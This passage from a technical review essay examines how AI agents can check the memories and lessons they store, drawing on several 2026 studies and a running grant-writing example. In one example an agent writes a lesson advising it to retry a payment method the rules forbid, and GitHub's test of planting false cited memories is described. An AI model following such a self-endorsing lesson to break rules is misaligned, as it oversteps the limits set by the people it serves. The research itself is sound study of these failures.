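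In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) built this kind of check into a Microsoft system. After each task, a separate "curator" agent reads the trajectory, proposes memories and tests the doubtful ones with read-only tools before saving them. A curator that has only the trajectory can go wrong in five ways. It may store an answer instead of the procedure that produced it, copy an inefficient route, generalize further than it can verify, miss parts of the environment that the agent never visited, or keep something that has since changed. In one run, such a curator kept the name of a database field, attrs_g3, that no longer existed.

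The researchers tested the system on a sequence of 40 database questions and changed the database's structure halfway through. The agent answered 39% of the questions correctly without memory, 70% with ordinary memory and 73% with checked memory. Almost all of the gain from 39% to 73%, which the paper's abstract reports, came from having any memory at all. The 95% intervals were ±16 points for ordinary memory and ±5 points for checked memory, so the 3-point difference could easily be chance, though checking may have made the results more consistent from run to run.

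Fixing outdated entries does not fully explain the difference either. On a score that also rewards using fewer queries, checked memory led by 0.055 before the database changed and by 0.065 at the end. The curator in this test also learned whether each answer was right, while the grant-writing agent would not get that feedback for months.

To check a claim about a preference, the agent has to ask the person or find a recorded statement. "I want short replies" supports the claim that this user wanted short replies when they said it, but they may have meant only the case in front of them, or changed their mind since. An agent can also ask the wrong person, or ask in a way that suggests the answer. If nobody replies, the claim stays unresolved. A person's answer is weaker evidence about anything other than their own wishes, so if the charity's director recalls a 15% cap, the agent should still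 check the guidelines.

### Keeping a link to the evidence

All of these checks are easier to repeat if the agent stores each claim's source, date and supporting passage. TierMem, a system by Zhu, Chen and colleagues, stores short summaries of past conversations, each with a link to the pages of the raw log behind it. The log never changes. When a question comes in, a small model checks whether the summaries are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the system reads the linked pages first and then searches more widely. It can afterwards save what it found in a new or existing summary, again with links.

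TierMem correctly answered 85.1% of 1,540 questions about long conversations. Using summaries alone gave 75.5%, and searching the raw log every time gave 87.3% but took nearly twice as much input. An otherwise identical version of TierMem without the links scored 83.6%. The links only make a difference when the system goes back to the log. On those questions, they raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.7%, which still left almost one in five answers wrong.

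TierMem calls the findings it writes back "verified", but this means only that they appear in the conversation. If a user misremembered a date, the finding would link to the message with the wrong date and still count as verified, without any check that the date is correct.

*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes how Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, stores memories. Each record contains a fact, a reason for storing it and citations to specific lines in the code files. The software instructs an agent to open the cited lines before it uses a memory. If the code contradicts the memory, or the lines don't exist, the agent should store a corrected version.

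In GitHub's example, the stored fact is that the API version "must match between client SDK, server routes, and documentation", with three citations to lines that all contain version 2.1.4. Opening the lines confirms that the numbers match today, but the claim that they must match is an inference, though a sensible one. If an agent later finds two different numbers, it can't tell from the citations whether the memory is wrong or the code contains the mistake the memory was meant to prevent.

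GitHub tested the system by planting false memories with citations to irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reports that agents consistently found the contradictions, but doesn't give the number of cases. False memories that cited relevant-looking code would have been a harder test. In a trial with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83% when it had none. Because the trial compared memory with no memory, it doesn't isolate the effect of checking citations.

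Copilot also stores users' preferences, which it can't check against code. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot stores them with citations that may include the user's own words, and uses its "best judgment" to decide whether they still apply.

*Epistemic Guard* describes a stricter design, in which the write gate accepts a statement only if it has a valid digital signature from one of five classes of source. The gate rejects the model's own narration and untrusted tool content. A lesson in the agent's own words would presumably fail, unless the software tied each of its claims to a signed record. A valid signature shows where a statement came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true.

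### Asking the same model again

Opening a document for every claim takes time, and some write gates rely on the model's own repeated judgment. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, have a model rate how strongly a text $c$ supports a candidate fact $m$, from 0 for contradicted to 1 for fully supported. The model does this $K$ times, and the gate admits the fact if the average reaches a threshold $\tau$:

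$$\hat{p}(m \mid c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k \ge \tau$$

They recommend five ratings and a threshold of 0.7. To test the gate, they took true facts and made a false copy of each by changing one detail, such as turning a move from Sweden into a move from Germany, so half of the candidates were false. On short synthetic texts, 1.2% of the facts the gate admitted were false, compared with 34.1% and 36.7% on two sets of real conversations.

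The first of these sets had 50 true facts and 50 false ones. At the reported rates, the gate admitted 29 true facts and 15 false ones, so it rejected 21 true facts, or 42%. Zhang and Li had put the true facts into the agent's memory beforehand, and the gate searched that memory for supporting context. It therefore admitted the 15 false facts even though it could often have found the right answer in memory.

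Rating each fact more times barely helped. On the synthetic texts, going from one rating to ten improved precision, the share of admitted facts that were true, by at most one or two percentage points. This would be expected if the model makes the same mistake each time, such as misreading a sentence, because averaging removes only random variation between answers. Changing the model from Qwen2.5-32B to Llama-3.3-70B helped more, reducing the share of false facts among those admitted from the first set of conversations from 34.1% to 19.0%.

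Zhang and Li say that consistency is only a proxy for correctness and can't replace fact-checking. The gate compares each fact with a source text, which is better than asking a model whether the fact is true. But that text is the agent's own history, so passing the gate shows only that the fact is consistent with that history.

*Phronix* (2026) describes a design for storing agents' knowledge as code where possible. A model's prediction enters the store only after a deterministic program has confirmed it. The program's result doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so it can catch an error that the model makes every time. Looking up the guidelines has part of this advantage because the 12% on the page doesn't depend on the agent's memory, but a model still has to find the page and read it correctly.

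### Review by other models

A different model may at least make different mistakes. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, use this idea in Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV), a procedure for building a store of lessons. EDV is meant to prevent what they call the Self-Confirmation Trap, in which an agent makes an error and then writes a lesson that endorses it. In their example, a task forbids paying for reservation changes with travel certificates. When the system refuses such a payment, the agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try the forbidden payment again.

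A lesson counts as a trap if the rules or the feedback show that the agent acted wrongly and the lesson recommends or justifies that action. An accurate note that the system refused the certificate is not a trap. A mistake that first appears when the model writes the lesson does not count either, so the trap rate understates how many lessons are wrong.

In EDV, two different models each attempt a task twice, without seeing each other's work. A third model compares the four trajectories and proposes one to three lessons. The first two models then review each lesson separately, using the task, the rules, the tool feedback and all four trajectories. A lesson enters memory only if both approve. None of the models has access to a reference answer or an official score, so the procedure could in principle run on tasks with no verifier. In these experiments, though, the reviewers could compare each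 lesson with written rules, which many real tasks lack.

Three people labelled the stored lessons from customer-service tasks in a simulated shop, without knowing which method had produced each one. They labelled 22.0% of the lessons as traps when an agent reflected on its own single attempt, compared with 16.0% for ReasoningBank, 11.0% for a version of ReasoningBank that compares four attempts by the same model, and 5.0% for EDV. Zhu and colleagues chose tasks with at least one failed attempt and don't report how many lessons they labelled, so the rates can't be generalised far. The methods also differ in ways other than the review step.

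A second test examined the review separately by applying different rules to one fixed pool of proposed lessons, which people had already labelled correct or incorrect.

| Rule | Lessons kept | Correct among those kept | Correct lessons kept | Incorrect lessons rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Reviewer A approves | 80.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Reviewer B approves | 76.8% | 91.7% | 88.0% | 68.0% |
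| Both approve (EDV) | 68.0% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| Random choice of the same number | 68.0% | 80.0% | 68.0% | 32.0% |

The 96.5% follows from the other figures. Let $\pi$ be the share of proposals that are correct, $r$ the share of correct ones that the gate keeps, and $s$ the share of incorrect ones that it rejects. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.82 \times 0.80}{0.82 \times 0.80 + 0.12 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.656}{0.680} \approx 0.965$$

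Out of 100 proposals, 80 are correct and 20 are not. The gate keeps an average of 65.6 correct proposals and 2.4 incorrect ones. It discards the other 32, of which 14.4, or 45%, are correct.

The second reviewer helped about as much as an independent one would. Reviewer A passed 40% of the incorrect lessons and reviewer B passed 32%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would pass the same incorrect lesson 12.8% of the time, and the actual figure was 12%. This is encouraging, but the sample may have been small. Zhu and colleagues warn that different models can make the same errors, and that reviewers may repeat misconceptions from their own attempts at the task.

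The review is also limited as a fact-check. The reviewers are prompted to reject by default and to turn down advice that is common sense, redundant or already in the rules, which may be why some of the correct lessons were lost. A rejection applies to the whole lesson and doesn't identify which claim was false, or whether any was. The prompt also puts the official rules and the agent's older lessons in the same field, so a reviewer could mistake an old error for a rule.

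The agent solved 88.6% of the shop tasks with the full procedure, 87.1% without the review step, and 82.2% without memory, so most of the gain came from comparing several trajectories. Adding the same kind of review to the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank raised its success rate from 86.0% to 86.4%.

### When few candidates are worth storing

The 96.5% depends heavily on 80% of the proposals being correct to begin with. The same gate would reach 87% if only half of them were correct, and 63% if only a fifth were.

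In *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026), two reviewers labelled 133 candidate memories taken from public records of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. After settling their disagreements, the reviewers rejected 114, set aside 19 for further review, and judged none safe to store automatically. An EDV-style gate that passed 12% of bad candidates would have stored about 16 of the 133.

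Eleven of the candidates had passed an automatic check for signs of verification, but the reviewers rejected all of them. The supposed evidence was usually standard output from a testing tool, warnings, file listings, failed edits or the agent's own account of its debugging. Text from a test run appeared near the claim but didn't test it.

The sample doesn't show how common good memories are, because Qi and colleagues picked candidates that a program had marked for storage or that were borderline, many of them already suspicious. Their standard was also strict. Besides being well supported, a memory had to be reusable and clear about its scope, and a true statement could fail on either ground. Before discussion, the reviewers gave the same label to only 58.6% of the candidates (a kappa of 0.208). They mostly disagreed about whether to reject a candidate or set it aside, and they never both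 called a candidate safe.

GovMem, the study's own gate, treats repetition as weak evidence. Five agents may repeat a claim because each discovered it, or because all five read the same outdated note. GovMem groups reports that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier source, looks for counterevidence, checks the claim's scope and then stores the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person. In 120 candidates from the researchers' own project, 37.1% of the memories stored by a simpler rule based on sources and scope were unsafe, compared with 3.2% for GovMem. However, GovMem sent 69% of the candidates to a person. A cruder policy of sending a person every claim without independent support had a similar unsafe rate (3.3%) and sent only 49%.

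### Repairing a claim instead of deleting the lesson

All of these gates accept or reject an entry as a whole, but someone who finds one false claim in a lesson can also correct it and keep the rest. Zhu and colleagues compared these options on shop tasks that had not been used to build the memory. They picked cases in which the agent's normal search returned a lesson that people had confirmed to be a trap. The agent then did 60 runs with the original lesson, 60 with the lesson removed, and 60 with the false claim corrected. The other search results stayed the same.

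The agent repeated the error in 50% of runs with the false lesson in place, 30% with the lesson removed, and 20% with the claim corrected. Task success was 40%, 55% and 65%, respectively.

Deleting the lesson only puts the agent back where it would have been without it. The error was tempting enough for an agent to make it once, and unsurprisingly it kept appearing in 30% of runs. A corrected lesson warns the agent where it is likely to go wrong. Deletion also loses the rest of the lesson. If the grant-writing agent deleted its whole lesson because the cap is 12% and not 15%, it would lose the record of the March rejection and its only advice for the next proposal.

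The evidence for repair over deletion is still weak. They differ by only 10 points, or six runs out of 60, and the paper doesn't say how many different tasks those runs cover, which may be far fewer than 60. The corrections had also been checked in advance, so repair was tested under good conditions. The reviewers in EDV would not have produced these corrections, because they only approve or reject.

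How easily an agent can repair a claim depends on what contradicted it. A document usually supplies the replacement, so the agent can write "12%, according to the 2026 guidelines". A failed database query shows that a field name is wrong but doesn't give the new name, so the agent has to look for it in the database's structure. An unresolved claim has no replacement, so the best the agent can do is leave it in the lesson and mark it unresolved. After any repair, the agent should reread the advice next to the claim, which may have made sense only with the old figure.

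## How a lesson can be wrong when each factual claim in it is true

Suppose the grant-writing agent has corrected the overhead cap to 12%. It has also confirmed from the charity's files that the foundation turned down the March proposal and that the budget section ran to three pages. All three claims are now true. But the foundation may have turned the proposal down because it had already spent that year's money, in which case the lesson's advice to keep the budget to one page has no basis.

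The error is in the causal claim, which the lesson makes with the word "because". If the splitter lists only the events, the agent will mark each one as supported without checking whether one caused the other. The main objection to splitting lessons is that this makes a lesson seem better confirmed than before, though nobody has checked the claim its advice depends on.

Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025) point out in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* that fact-checkers often reject a claim because it gets a cause wrong, but automated methods have lacked a dedicated step for finding these errors.

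### True statements in a misleading order

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested the objection on stories. They had a model break 1,303 summaries of books and TV episodes into events, shuffle the events within each summary, and rewrite them as smooth text. In one example, a woman leaves a violent partner and then goes out with another man. The shuffled version puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

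Zheng and colleagues tested whether scoring methods rated true summaries above shuffled ones, using a measure on which guessing gets 50%. FActScore's method, which checks each atomic fact separately, got 50.45% with gpt-4o-mini. The same model got 64.23% when it judged each summary as a whole. A method that splits the text but also compares the order of events with the source got 65.25%.

FActScore's result is almost inevitable, because shuffling leaves the individual facts intact. The more informative result is that restoring one relation, the order of events, recovered everything lost by splitting the text instead of judging it whole. But 65% is still poor, and judging the whole text doesn't solve the problem either. A model also wrote all the shuffled texts, which may differ from the misleading accounts that people or agents produce on their own.

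### Checking a memory in parts or as a whole

*Memory Is a Derivation* studies the same problem in agents' memories, with an audit method called DerivAudit. The method lists each memory's "semantic obligations", which are all the claims, relations and qualifications that need support for the memory to hold. For "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", the obligations are that the user moved, that the user got the job, and that the job caused the move. A memory $m$ counts as supported by evidence $E$ only if every obligation does:

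$$Y(m, E) = \mathbf{1}[\forall o \in \mathcal{O}(m),\ \ell(o, E) = \text{supported}]$$

Here $\mathcal{O}(m)$ is the set of obligations and $\ell(o, E)$ is the verdict on one of them.

The paper also proves a short lemma about checkers that see only a list of parts. If two memories produce the same list and come with the same evidence, but differ in a relation that the evidence supports in only one of them, the checker receives identical input for both. It therefore has to give them the same score, however good the checking model is. For example, "The foundation turned down the proposal because of its long budget section" and "The foundation turned down the proposal, which had a long budget section" both reduce to a rejection and a long section.

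The lemma does not apply if the checker also sees the original text or if the list includes the relation. It is therefore a reason to keep connecting claims on the list, but it does not establish whether splitting works when they are included.

To measure the loss, the researchers gave models 512 test memories and varied only how they presented each memory for checking. The table shows how many unsupported relations each method caught and how many valid memories it kept among the 39 that needed evidence from several passages.

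| What the model checked | Qwen: unsupported relations caught | Qwen: valid memories kept | Gemma: unsupported relations caught | Gemma: valid memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole memory | 60.8% | 84.6% | 93.7% | 92.3% |
| Atomic claims, one at a time | 16.5% | 74.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Questions about who did what | 39.2% | 56.4% | 97.5% | 20.5% |
| Obligations, one at a time | 29.1% | 89.7% | 98.7% | 76.9% |
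| Claims and relations in one list | 59.5% | 94.9% | not reported | 0% |

Checking atomic claims was the worst method for catching unsupported relations on both models. A third model, Llama, also caught none this way, but caught 59.5% when it judged the whole memory. Results should not be compared across models, because the researchers tuned the acceptance cutoff on Qwen but used the other models' plain yes-or-no answers.

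Putting the relations back on the list helped, but how much depended on the model. When checking obligations one at a time, Gemma caught almost all the unsupported relations, while Qwen caught 29.1%, less than half as many as when it judged the whole memory. A model can check a relation only if it is on the list, and it may still judge that relation incorrectly. Small changes in presentation also mattered. Gemma rejected 505 of the 512 memories when each came with a diagram of its structure with the connections shuffled.

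When each method was tested with nine prompts, the choice of prompt often mattered more than the choice of method. On Qwen, judging the whole memory, checking obligations and asking questions scored within two points of each other. The atomic claims method still scored lower, even with its best prompt.

However, when the researchers supplied the correct list of parts and the correct evidence for a separate set of 235 records, Qwen caught 55.5% of unsupported memories by checking the parts and only 29.2% by judging the whole. These percentages can't be compared with those in the table because the set is different, but they suggest that much of the trouble comes from bad lists and badly chosen evidence, which a better splitter could improve.

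### What happened with real memories

The researchers also examined 400 unedited memories that models had written from long conversations. They labelled each memory twice, first using only the passages the model had cited and then adding up to 12 more from the earlier history. The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51.0% in the other. The added passages supported most of these, but about a fifth of all 400 memories remained unsupported.

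In one of the unsupported memories, Sharon Brown is actively building a sports academy with the support of her social network. In the conversation, she only hopes to set up the academy and, separately, has a supportive social network. Checking atomic claims could catch the first error, since "she is building an academy" is false on its own. The invented link between her friends and the academy is harder to catch because she does have supportive friends.

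Another memory records that Tim has been learning the violin for about four months. He was learning the violin, but the four months referred to the piano. The passages the writer cited seemed to support the memory, and a reader could see the error only by checking the wider history. Claims that connect facts can therefore be wrong even when they aren't about causes. A lesson might likewise attach a 30-day deadline to the wrong grant programme, even though both the deadline and the programme are real.

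The labels were clear enough on 391 of the memories to test write gates, which decide whether a memory is stored. Of these memories, 78 were unsupported, and the gates admitted between 59.0% and 89.7% of them. Adding more history helped valid memories with incomplete citations, but it made Gemma and Llama admit more unsupported ones. When the gate also listed the obligations, it admitted fewer of the 78 than with the added history alone: 14 fewer on Gemma, three fewer on Qwen and one fewer on Llama.

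The gates would only slightly reduce the share of stored memories that are unsupported. With no gate, 78 of the 391 memories, or 20%, would be unsupported. Qwen's gate with the wider history and the obligations would store 284 valid memories and 60 unsupported ones, so 17% would be unsupported. The strictest gate, which used Gemma, would leave 14% unsupported.

Models supplied most of the labels behind these figures, although human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels they sampled. The memories are mostly facts about users, with few explicit relations and almost no strategies. Lessons draw conclusions from what happened, so connecting claims probably matter more in them, but how often those claims are wrong is still unknown.

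### How good evidence can make a bad connection look sound

Gates admit so much partly because evidence for the parts of a memory makes the whole seem plausible. The researchers built 70 families of test cases, each with a valid and an invalid memory. In one version the relevant evidence was close together, and in the other it was spread across the history. With spread-out evidence, Qwen detected only 8.6% of the invalid memories when judging them whole and 11.4% when it also had the obligations.

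Valid memories often combine evidence from several places, so a checker has to accept some combinations. That makes false combinations harder to reject. One paper calls this the distributed-evidence paradox.

When the passages supported the individual claims in a memory, Qwen tended to accept the invented relation between them as well. Judging each memory as a whole, it accepted 88.4% of the invalid memories when they came with plausible passages. When the researchers replaced those passages with irrelevant ones of the same length, it accepted 10.1%, so the length of the evidence does not explain the result.

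The rejection letter and the three-page budget are the kind of passages that misled Qwen. An agent that checks its lessons carefully may find both, read them together, and become more confident that length caused the rejection, though neither document is evidence that it did.

### How errors build up over many checks

Adding more checks has a cost of its own. Suppose a gate admits a lesson only if all its claims pass, and each check passes a true claim with probability $p$. If the checks make independent errors, an entirely true lesson with $n$ claims passes with probability

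$$P(\text{all pass}) = p^n, \qquad 0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$$

A gate that rejects a lesson when any of its claims fails a check will reject some lessons whose claims are all true. If the check passes 97% of true claims, the gate rejects about one in four such lessons with ten claims each. To keep 95% of them, the check would have to pass about 99.5% of true claims. The gate rejects fewer if the errors tend to fall on the same lessons.

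DerivAudit tested this by taking supported memories and asking the models to check extra claims that earlier audits had found to be true, while leaving the memories and the evidence unchanged.

| Model | Valid memories admitted, no extra claims | Two extra claims | Four extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99.4% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Gemma | 93.3% | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| Llama | 97.4% | not tested | 35.5% |

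The paper calls this accumulated verification noise. Qwen's decisions barely changed, but its confidence fell on almost every memory, so it might have rejected many more under a stricter cutoff. The drop on Gemma is far too large to come from the multiplication above. Four extra independent checks would cut admission from 93.3% to 2.6% only if each passed a true claim about 41% of the time.

The drop may also be this steep because the evidence shown to the model did not support the extra claims. Those claims came from other memories of the same conversation, but the evidence did not change when they were added. If it did not support them, a careful model would be right to answer no. The experiment therefore shows that adding claims to a gate's list can make it reject valid memories, but not that checking true claims is inherently this error-prone.

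Rejecting valid memories does harm too. When researchers replaced one correct memory with a distorted one, models failed 84 to 93 percentage points more often on questions that the distortion affected. Removing the correct memory raised failures by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that only that memory could answer. These figures exaggerate the harm in ordinary use because the researchers chose questions that depended on the memory, but both kinds of error still matter.

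An agent can avoid much of the build-up of checking errors by recording a verdict for each claim instead of rejecting the whole lesson when one claim fails. If a lesson has ten true claims and the agent judges each correctly 97% of the time, it will make 0.3 wrong verdicts per lesson on average, and each wrong verdict will affect only that claim and any advice that depends on it.

### Checking the connection as its own claim

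The most direct reply to the objection is to list the causal claim as a separate item to check. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example in which a claim about a gene includes two true effects and a false third one, that the gene causes certain neurons to degenerate. The checker accepted the claim as a whole but rejected the false effect when each effect was a separate item. Splitting exposed the causal error in this case because the causal relation was itself one of the items.

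Models tend to report causal links that aren't there. In *SERE*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini whether one event in a text caused another. Across three datasets, it found 80% to 92% of the true causal pairs, but only 5% to 28% of the pairs it called causal were. Causal pairs can be rare in such datasets, which lowers the share of correct causal labels, and the model is now old. Giving it one causal and one non-causal example with a similar structure raised that share to between 14% and 48%, but the model then found only 36% to 55% of the true causal pairs.

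*CHECKWHY* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can verify the causal relation itself. Each of its 19,596 items pairs a "why" claim with evidence that supports it, refutes it or leaves it open. One claim is that military crises lowered the silver content of Roman coins. The argument for it has intermediate steps, in which the crises damaged public finances, the state issued more money and each coin then contained less silver. GPT-4 chose the right label 49.6% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

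On items with two possible labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.8% when it received these steps, but was 57.0% when it had to construct them from the starting evidence. With all the evidence but no chain, its accuracy was 72.5%. The benefit therefore seems to come from evidence about the intermediate steps rather than from writing out a plausible chain. Because GPT-4 generated much of the material and the labels depend on the supplied evidence, the test measures reasoning from given texts more than knowledge of real causes.

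For the grant lesson, the intermediate steps would be these: a reviewer objected to the length, the objection lowered the proposal's score, and the lower score put it below the cutoff. Review notes might show the first step, and a score sheet the other two. If the charity has neither, the agent should mark the connecting claim unresolved, even if the explanation sounds reasonable. It also helps to ask the model which passage establishes the cause, because asking only whether the length caused the rejection makes it more likely to say yes.

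Some causal connections are easier to check than others. If a lesson attributes a crash to a missing file and the error message names that file, the log is strong evidence for that explanation. If the only evidence is that one event followed another, the agent would need further attempts to test whether the first caused the second.

### Adding a check of the whole lesson

A splitter can overlook a connecting claim, especially one that the lesson only implies. A final check of the complete text can catch some of these. The appendix to *Memory Is a Derivation* includes a prompt for this check, which instructs the model to assume that every listed claim has support and then check whether the evidence also supports everything else in the memory, such as relations, circumstances and attributes attached to particular people. The paper gives no separate score for this prompt.

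Asking this question about the grant lesson would bring up the cause of the rejection, if the splitter had missed it, and also the step from that cause to the advice. Even if the panel did object to three pages, the budget doesn't have to be one page, since two might have been fine. No document in the charity's files can settle this, so the step is partly a judgment and the agent should label it as one.

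Checking a lesson as a whole takes one extra model call, while checking obligations one at a time took 2.2 times as many calls as judging each memory once. But the whole-lesson check should supplement the checks of the parts, not replace them. Judging the whole caught 60.8% of unsupported relations on Qwen in the main test, but only 8.6% of invalid memories when the evidence was spread out. It also doesn't identify which claim the agent should repair.

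### Limiting the number of checks

Several fact-checking studies found little benefit from splitting claims more finely. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting left GPT-4's performance almost unchanged and had mixed effects on specialized checkers, at two to four times the cost. In *Atomic-SNLI* (2026), four small models were each 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points less accurate when judging atomic facts than when judging whole sentences. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into sub-questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some questions drew the model's attention away from the central point.

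The strength of the checker may explain some of the disagreement. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that splitting helps weak checkers more than strong ones and that trivial claims can inflate a score.

The evidence supplied with each part may also affect whether splitting a claim helps. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. Judging each rumour whole gave a macro-F1 of 0.564. When the model received the smaller claims with correct verdicts and separate evidence for each, the score rose to 0.627. Repeating all the evidence after each claim gave 0.587, which was not a clear improvement.

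People supplied those correct verdicts, which an agent wouldn't have. With a model's own verdicts, the score was 0.596 with separate evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence, well below the score for judging the rumour whole. An agent that splits its lessons should therefore find a specific passage for each claim rather than paste the entire trajectory into every check.

Akhter and colleagues also argue that leaving a claim unresolved does less harm than giving a wrong verdict. In their test, a weaker checker that abstained on 35% of the smaller claims led to almost the same final score as a stronger one that abstained on 16%. This evidence is thin because the weaker checker's results varied a lot between runs, but the advice is sensible for connecting claims, which models tend to confirm too often.

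Deciding first which sentences need splitting can reduce the number of checks. *ElementCheck* (2026) prompts a model to estimate how much each sentence would benefit from being split. The prompt treats sentences with several linked facts, including causal links, as good candidates, but not simple statements. Careless splitting can lose the relation between linked facts, so these sentences need the most attention to the claims that connect them.

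When checking a lesson, the agent can start with the claims that the advice depends on. If the agent had the date of the foundation's March rejection wrong by a week, "keep the budget to one page" would be just as good or bad as advice. If the foundation had rejected the proposal because it had run out of money, the advice would lose its only support. The agent should therefore check why the foundation rejected the proposal before checking the exact date.

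## Storing judgments as provisional

After checking the grant lesson, the agent has documents that support some of the lesson's claims. It still has no evidence for "open with the impact story" or "keep the budget to one page", but it needs some guidance for the next proposal. It can store and follow this advice as long as it marks the advice as unconfirmed and records what would change that status.

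Without such a mark, it is hard to tell a guess from a fact later. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 copies of an agent on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with text files as their only memory between hourly resets. One agent recorded as a fact that it could not place a certain rock. It later happened to try again at a greater height and succeeded, and the rock helped it reach the island's highest point. Another agent recorded that the command for placing blocks could not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this false belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. A label such as "unconfirmed" might have given the agents a reason to retest these beliefs, though the label alone would not have corrected them.

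### What the record needs

A record for a judgment needs its text, its scope, the factual claims it rests on, a confidence or status, a date, and conditions for promotion and expiry. For "open with the impact story", with some invented details, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | Open with the impact story. |
| Scope | Proposals to this foundation's community grants programme |
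| Origin | The agent wrote it on 9 June 2026, after the foundation turned down the March proposal |
| Rests on | The March proposal opened with something else (not yet checked); the panel gives weight to the opening (unresolved) |
| Evidence | No outcomes yet |
| Confidence and status | Low; untested |
| Grounds for promotion | Written advice from a programme officer, or decisions on proposals with different openings |
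| Review | 9 June 2027, or earlier if the foundation publishes new guidelines |

Filling in the "rests on" field exposes a gap in the lesson. The only reason recorded for the rejection is the length of the budget, which is unrelated to the impact story. The agent can at least check the submitted file to see how the March proposal began. If it began with the impact story, the foundation has already rejected a proposal that followed this advice.

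The budget advice needs its own record because it depends on different claims, including the claim that the guidelines allow a one-page budget. If that claim turns out to be false, the software can follow its link to the budget advice and suspend that advice, leaving the advice about the impact story unchanged.

The stored lesson should stay worded as an instruction. If the agent rewrote it as "the foundation prefers an impact story", a later reader could mistake it for something the foundation had told the charity. Its scope should also start narrow, because it came from a single rejection. Advice that suits this foundation could harm a government application that prescribes the order of its sections.

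The review date matters more for judgments than for facts. An agent that stores the wrong overhead cap will probably see the right one the next time it opens the guidelines. But no document will contradict "open with the impact story", so that advice could stay in memory unreviewed for years. On the review date, the agent can check whether the supporting claims still hold and ask a person whether to keep the advice.

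### Separate stores for facts and opinions

Some memory systems already keep opinions apart from facts. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Hindsight with four stores: facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, summaries of people and things, and the agent's opinions. The system stores each opinion with a confidence from 0 to 1, the time when the agent formed it, and the people and things it mentions. One example is "Python is better for data science because of libraries like pandas", with a confidence of 0.85.

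When a new fact arrives, the software looks for opinions that mention the same things or have a similar meaning. A language model then classifies the fact's bearing on each opinion, and the software changes the confidence $c$ to $c'$:

$$c' = \begin{cases} \min(c + \alpha,\ 1) & \text{if the fact reinforces the opinion} \\ \max(c - \alpha,\ 0) & \text{if it weakens the opinion} \\ \max(c - 2\alpha,\ 0) & \text{if it contradicts the opinion} \\ c & \text{if it is neutral} \end{cases}$$

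Here $\alpha$ is a step size that the developer chooses. In another example, confidence that Python is the best general-purpose language for data science rises from 0.70 to 0.85 and later falls to 0.55, which fits a step of 0.15. After a contradiction, the system may also reword the opinion, in this case to say that Python is strong but has trade-offs.

Unlike the record above, an opinion in Hindsight has no scope, expiry condition or links to the particular facts it rests on. The pandas example also combines a judgment, a fact and a "because" in one entry with one confidence score. Hindsight sorts whole entries into stores and, by design, does not split them. It extracts two to five long narrative facts from each conversation.

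Judgments can also end up in the wrong store. The prompt for writing objective summaries of people gives "John is detail-oriented and methodical in his approach" as a good example, although that is a judgment about him. Summaries have no confidence score, so nothing would show an agent that this one is open to doubt.

The confidence score measures how strongly the agent holds an opinion, not the probability that the opinion is right. It depends partly on the agent's settings for skepticism, literalism and empathy. In one illustration, two agents with the same facts about remote work but opposite settings form opposite opinions.

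On LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, an open 20-billion-parameter model scored 39.0% with the whole history in its prompt and 83.6% with Hindsight. The gain is for the full system, which includes four search methods and a model that reorders the results. Latimer and colleagues do not report how the system performs without the separation of facts from opinions. They also used neutral settings that discouraged strong opinions, because the benchmark tests factual recall. The result is therefore almost no evidence about the opinion store. Three of the seven authors work for Vectorize.io, the company that develops Hindsight, which is another reason to want an independent test.

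MemIR, the system in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, has a stricter rule for facts. A claim $x$ can serve as a fact only if at least one stored passage supports it:

$$\emptyset \neq \mathrm{sup}(x) \subseteq \mathcal{S}$$

where $\mathrm{sup}(x)$ is the set of passages that support $x$, and $\mathcal{S}$ contains passages copied word for word from the conversation. Names, dates and topics can help the software find a claim but cannot count as facts themselves. If a search result leads to no supported claim, the software discards it.

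MemIR has no store for judgments. If the charity's director recommended the impact story in a chat, MemIR could store the fact that she recommended it, with her message as the source. But the rule doesn't restrict who wrote the supporting passage, so a message in which the agent suggested the story could also be used as a source. A developer who adopts the rule for lessons should record the speaker and not count the agent's own advice as support for that advice.

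On the BEAM-100K benchmark of long conversations, MemIR averaged 48.3 out of 100, against 40.7 for the best competing system. On questions whose answers were not in the conversations, it scored 37.5, against 25.0 for the next best. The rule may therefore help an agent avoid unsupported answers, though MemIR still did poorly on these questions. Both benchmarks test dialogue memory, so neither result applies directly to advice.

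### Pending claims and provisional lessons

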